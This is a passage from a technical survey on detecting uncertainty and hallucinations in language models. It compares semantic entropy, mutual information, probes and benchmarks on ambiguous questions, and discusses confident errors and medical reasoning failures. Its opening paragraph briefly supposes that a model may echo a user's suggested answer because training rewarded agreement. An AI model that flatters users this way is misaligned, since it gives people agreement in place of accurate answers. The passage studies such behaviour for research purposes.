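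The method assumes that correct answers are independent, so mentioning one should not change the probability of another. A model may violate this assumption for reasons unrelated to missing knowledge. It might repeat a suggested answer because its training rewarded agreement with users, or avoid one because it treats the repeated question as a request for something new. A false answer that the model gives regardless of suggestions would still score close to zero.

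### Tests on ambiguous questions

Most detection tests use questions with one right answer, so any uncertainty comes from the model. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, built a test with several right answers per question. They define epistemic uncertainty as the KL divergence from the true distribution of answers to the model's distribution, the definition also used by the feature-gap method. They estimated the true distribution by counting statements of each answer in Wikipedia. For a question asking for one component of the fire triangle, they found 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29.

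They did this for 468 questions from the MAQA dataset and 2,553 from AmbigQA. The table shows how often each method ranked the question with more epistemic uncertainty above the other. Chance is 0.5. The ranges cover three models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. For mutual information, they treated the three models as an ensemble.

| Method | TriviaQA (one answer) | AmbigQA | MAQA |
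|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.57–0.67 | 0.52–0.59 |
| Repeated prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.56–0.66 | 0.53–0.60 |
| Linear probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.56–0.59 | 0.57–0.65 |
| Mutual information, three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.58–0.60 | 0.50–0.51 |

Mutual information was among the best methods on TriviaQA but fell to chance on MAQA. Repeated prompting, which was designed for questions with several answers, did no better than semantic entropy. The three models are not samples from a weight posterior, but they were pretrained separately, whereas adapters share one base model. The three models' failure is therefore discouraging for adapters too, although nobody has tested adapters this way.

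The linear probe's low scores do not necessarily contradict the success of Ahdritz and colleagues, because the tasks differ. Their probe predicted whether a larger model's next-token prediction would be confident. The probe in this test predicted how far a whole distribution of answers was from the true one, using only the hidden state at the end of the question.

The definition is also a poor match for confabulation, because the test measures how closely a model reproduces the proportions of answers in Wikipedia, not how often it invents an answer. A model that answers "heat" 98% of the time and gives each of the other two components 1% of the time is always right, yet its epistemic uncertainty is 1.9 nats because its proportions differ from Wikipedia's.

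Goloburda and colleagues avoid this problem by marking answers right or wrong. They wrote 539 questions in three versions: one with a single answer, one with several acceptable answers and one too vague to answer. In the version with several answers, a model might have to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. For the vague version, the only correct response was to ask for clarification. They tested 16 scoring methods, none of them weight-space methods or probes, on five models, including GPT-4.1. The table gives the average prediction–rejection ratio, where higher is better.

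| Method | One answer | Several good answers | One answer, mixed with vague questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Entropy without grouping | 0.587 | 0.425 | 0.439 |
| Asking the model for its confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

All 16 methods did worse on average in both harder settings, for opposite reasons. When several answers were good, the models spread their probability over them, so uncertainty was high even for right answers. When the question was vague, the models nearly always picked one interpretation and answered consistently, so uncertainty was lower than for wrong answers to clear questions. Ambiguity can therefore look like missing knowledge or like knowledge, depending on its form. *MAQA* (2024), which introduced the multi-answer questions behind both tests, also found that AUROC fell more when questions had several good answers than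 when their wording was ambiguous.

### Separating ambiguity by looking at the question

Some newer methods get better results by examining the question or the content of the answers as well as their spread. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses a second language model to judge whether sampled answers differ because of ambiguity, a knowledge gap or both. To check these judgments, the researchers clarified the questions and measured uncertainty again. Uncertainty fell most for questions judged ambiguous, for example by 67% with the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B and by 37% with the base version, and least for questions where the second model had blamed a knowledge gap.

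*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) estimates ambiguity only from the plausible interpretations of the question, arguing that answers can be misleading evidence of ambiguity. For "Who won the championship in 2024?", a system could list several sports before trying to answer. This also saves computation if the system is going to ask for clarification anyway.

*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that adding information about ambiguity to ordinary uncertainty scores improved error prediction for every model, dataset and uncertainty measure it tested. The method needs training questions with ambiguity labels, which many subjects lack. A weight-space score could be combined with an ambiguity estimate in the same way. High uncertainty on a clear question would then point to missing knowledge even if all the weight settings shared the same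 guesses, but the combined method would still miss confident false beliefs.

### The dispute over mutual information

The test results raise the question of whether mutual information measures epistemic uncertainty at all. Tomov and colleagues prove that it can serve as a guide when there is only one right answer. Mutual information can't exceed predictive entropy, so when it is high, the averaged prediction is spread out and the right answer can't have a very high probability. For example, if no answer has a probability above 0.5, epistemic uncertainty by their definition is at least 0.69 nats.

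Low mutual information does not guarantee low epistemic uncertainty. If every setting of the weights gives the same distribution over answers, and the only right answer has a probability of 0.01, the mutual information is zero but the epistemic uncertainty is 4.6 nats. Tomov and colleagues show only that such cases must be uncommon if the models are accurate on average and usually confident.

They prove that when a question has several right answers, even high mutual information need not mean missing knowledge. Suppose three settings of the weights each give probability 1 to a different component of the fire triangle. Their predictions differ as much as three predictions can, and the mutual information is $\ln 3$, or 1.10 nats. But their average gives each component a probability of one third, which is only 0.004 nats from the distribution in Wikipedia.

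Defenders of mutual information can reply that these three settings could not have come from a correct posterior. A setting that is certain of "heat" would give almost no probability to the training sentences that name fuel or oxygen, and Bayes' rule would eliminate it. For a correct posterior, the link with epistemic uncertainty follows from another way to write mutual information:

$$I(y;\theta\mid x,D)=\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta\mid D)}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x,\theta)\,\|\,p(y\mid x,D)\big)\Big]$$

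Each term is the epistemic uncertainty that the averaged prediction would have if $\theta$ were the true setting. If the posterior gives the correct probability that each setting is the true one, mutual information equals the expected epistemic uncertainty under the critics' definition. This assumption corresponds to the well-specified prior and likelihood that Simeone and Romano require.

The proofs by Tomov and colleagues therefore show that mutual information can fail for an arbitrary collection of models, not that it fails for a correct posterior. But nobody has a correct posterior for a large language model. Disagreement between adapters depends on fitted prior widths, noise levels and a single pretrained base, so this defence of mutual information does not apply to adapters without further evidence. In the experiment by Tomov and colleagues, mutual information failed for one real collection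 of models, which matters more in practice than the theoretical guarantee.

Even a correct posterior over the weights would measure only the uncertainty left after training on the text, not whether the text is true. If websites keep repeating a misconception, a model that predicts those websites well will repeat it too. More text of the same kind would concentrate the posterior on weights that repeat the misconception. Mutual information would then be low even though the answer is wrong.

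Mutual information also ranks ignorance awkwardly. If half the weight settings give one answer a probability of 1 and the other half give another answer a probability of 1, the mutual information is 0.69 nats. If the settings' probabilities for the first answer are instead spread evenly from 0 to 1, it is only 0.19 nats, even though this posterior seems to express more complete ignorance because it favours no probability over another.

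### Confident errors despite knowledge

Some confident errors involve neither a missing fact nor a false belief. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions that a model answered correctly every time. They then asked the same questions in different settings. In one, a child asks for help with a school project. In another, two students, Alice and Bob, are preparing for a test, and the text contains a few spelling mistakes.

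The models got some of the questions wrong in the new settings. The researchers measured certainty by the first token's probability, by its lead over the second most likely token and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still fell on the certain side of the threshold. These errors were not just noise, because with Llama on TriviaQA, the sets of high-probability errors in the two settings overlapped by 27%, compared with 4% for random sets of errors of the same size.

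Instruction-tuned models were more often confidently wrong. In the child's version, about 20% of Mistral's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of instruction-tuned Mistral's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. This fits the argument that later training can make guesses more confident, but the study did not test whether the marking rule was the cause.

These errors are arbitrary in the sense that a change of tone alters the answer, but a new random seed often does not, so resampling misses some of them. Varying the wording would be a more direct check. Simhi and colleagues measured certainty with one set of weights at a time, so it is unknown whether several adapters would disagree about these answers. They excluded firmly held false beliefs and left them to future work.

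A second study, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), sorts errors by knowledge and certainty. It counts a fact as known if the model consistently gives it when asked directly, and as missing if the model consistently fails to. Among errors on known facts, 9% to 43% were made with high certainty, depending on the model and test.

The study tested this division with steering, which changes a model's hidden states while it answers. Steering can bring out knowledge that the weights contain but cannot supply a fact they lack. It corrected up to 22% of the errors on known facts and fewer than 8% of the errors on missing ones. This difference supports the division, although most errors on known facts remained. The study also found that methods that reduced errors well on average could do poorly on confident errors. Probes trained on confident errors did 1% to 5% better than general methods.

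### Errors of reasoning

Outside trivia, missing facts may not be the main cause of errors. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, tested ways to reduce medical errors, such as step-by-step reasoning and web search. Physicians attributed 64% to 72% of the remaining hallucinations to failures of causal or temporal reasoning rather than gaps in knowledge.

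The tasks probably influenced that figure. Models had to put the events in 20 published case reports in order, explain laboratory results in relation to symptoms, and suggest diagnoses. The first two tasks mainly test temporal and causal reasoning, and the reports supplied most of the facts. In one case, GPT-4o's timeline omitted a gastric bypass from six years earlier, which was crucial to the diagnosis. The seven annotators also often disagreed about the type of error, with an average overlap of only 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of the field, advises caution because the finding comes from one study and one dataset.

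Errors like these come from faulty reasoning, so even a perfect measure of missing knowledge could miss them. Different weight settings might still produce different timelines from the same report, and that disagreement could be a useful warning. It would indicate unstable reasoning, though, and adding medical facts to the training data might not reduce it. If all the settings made the same reasoning mistake, their scores would again match those of a known fact.
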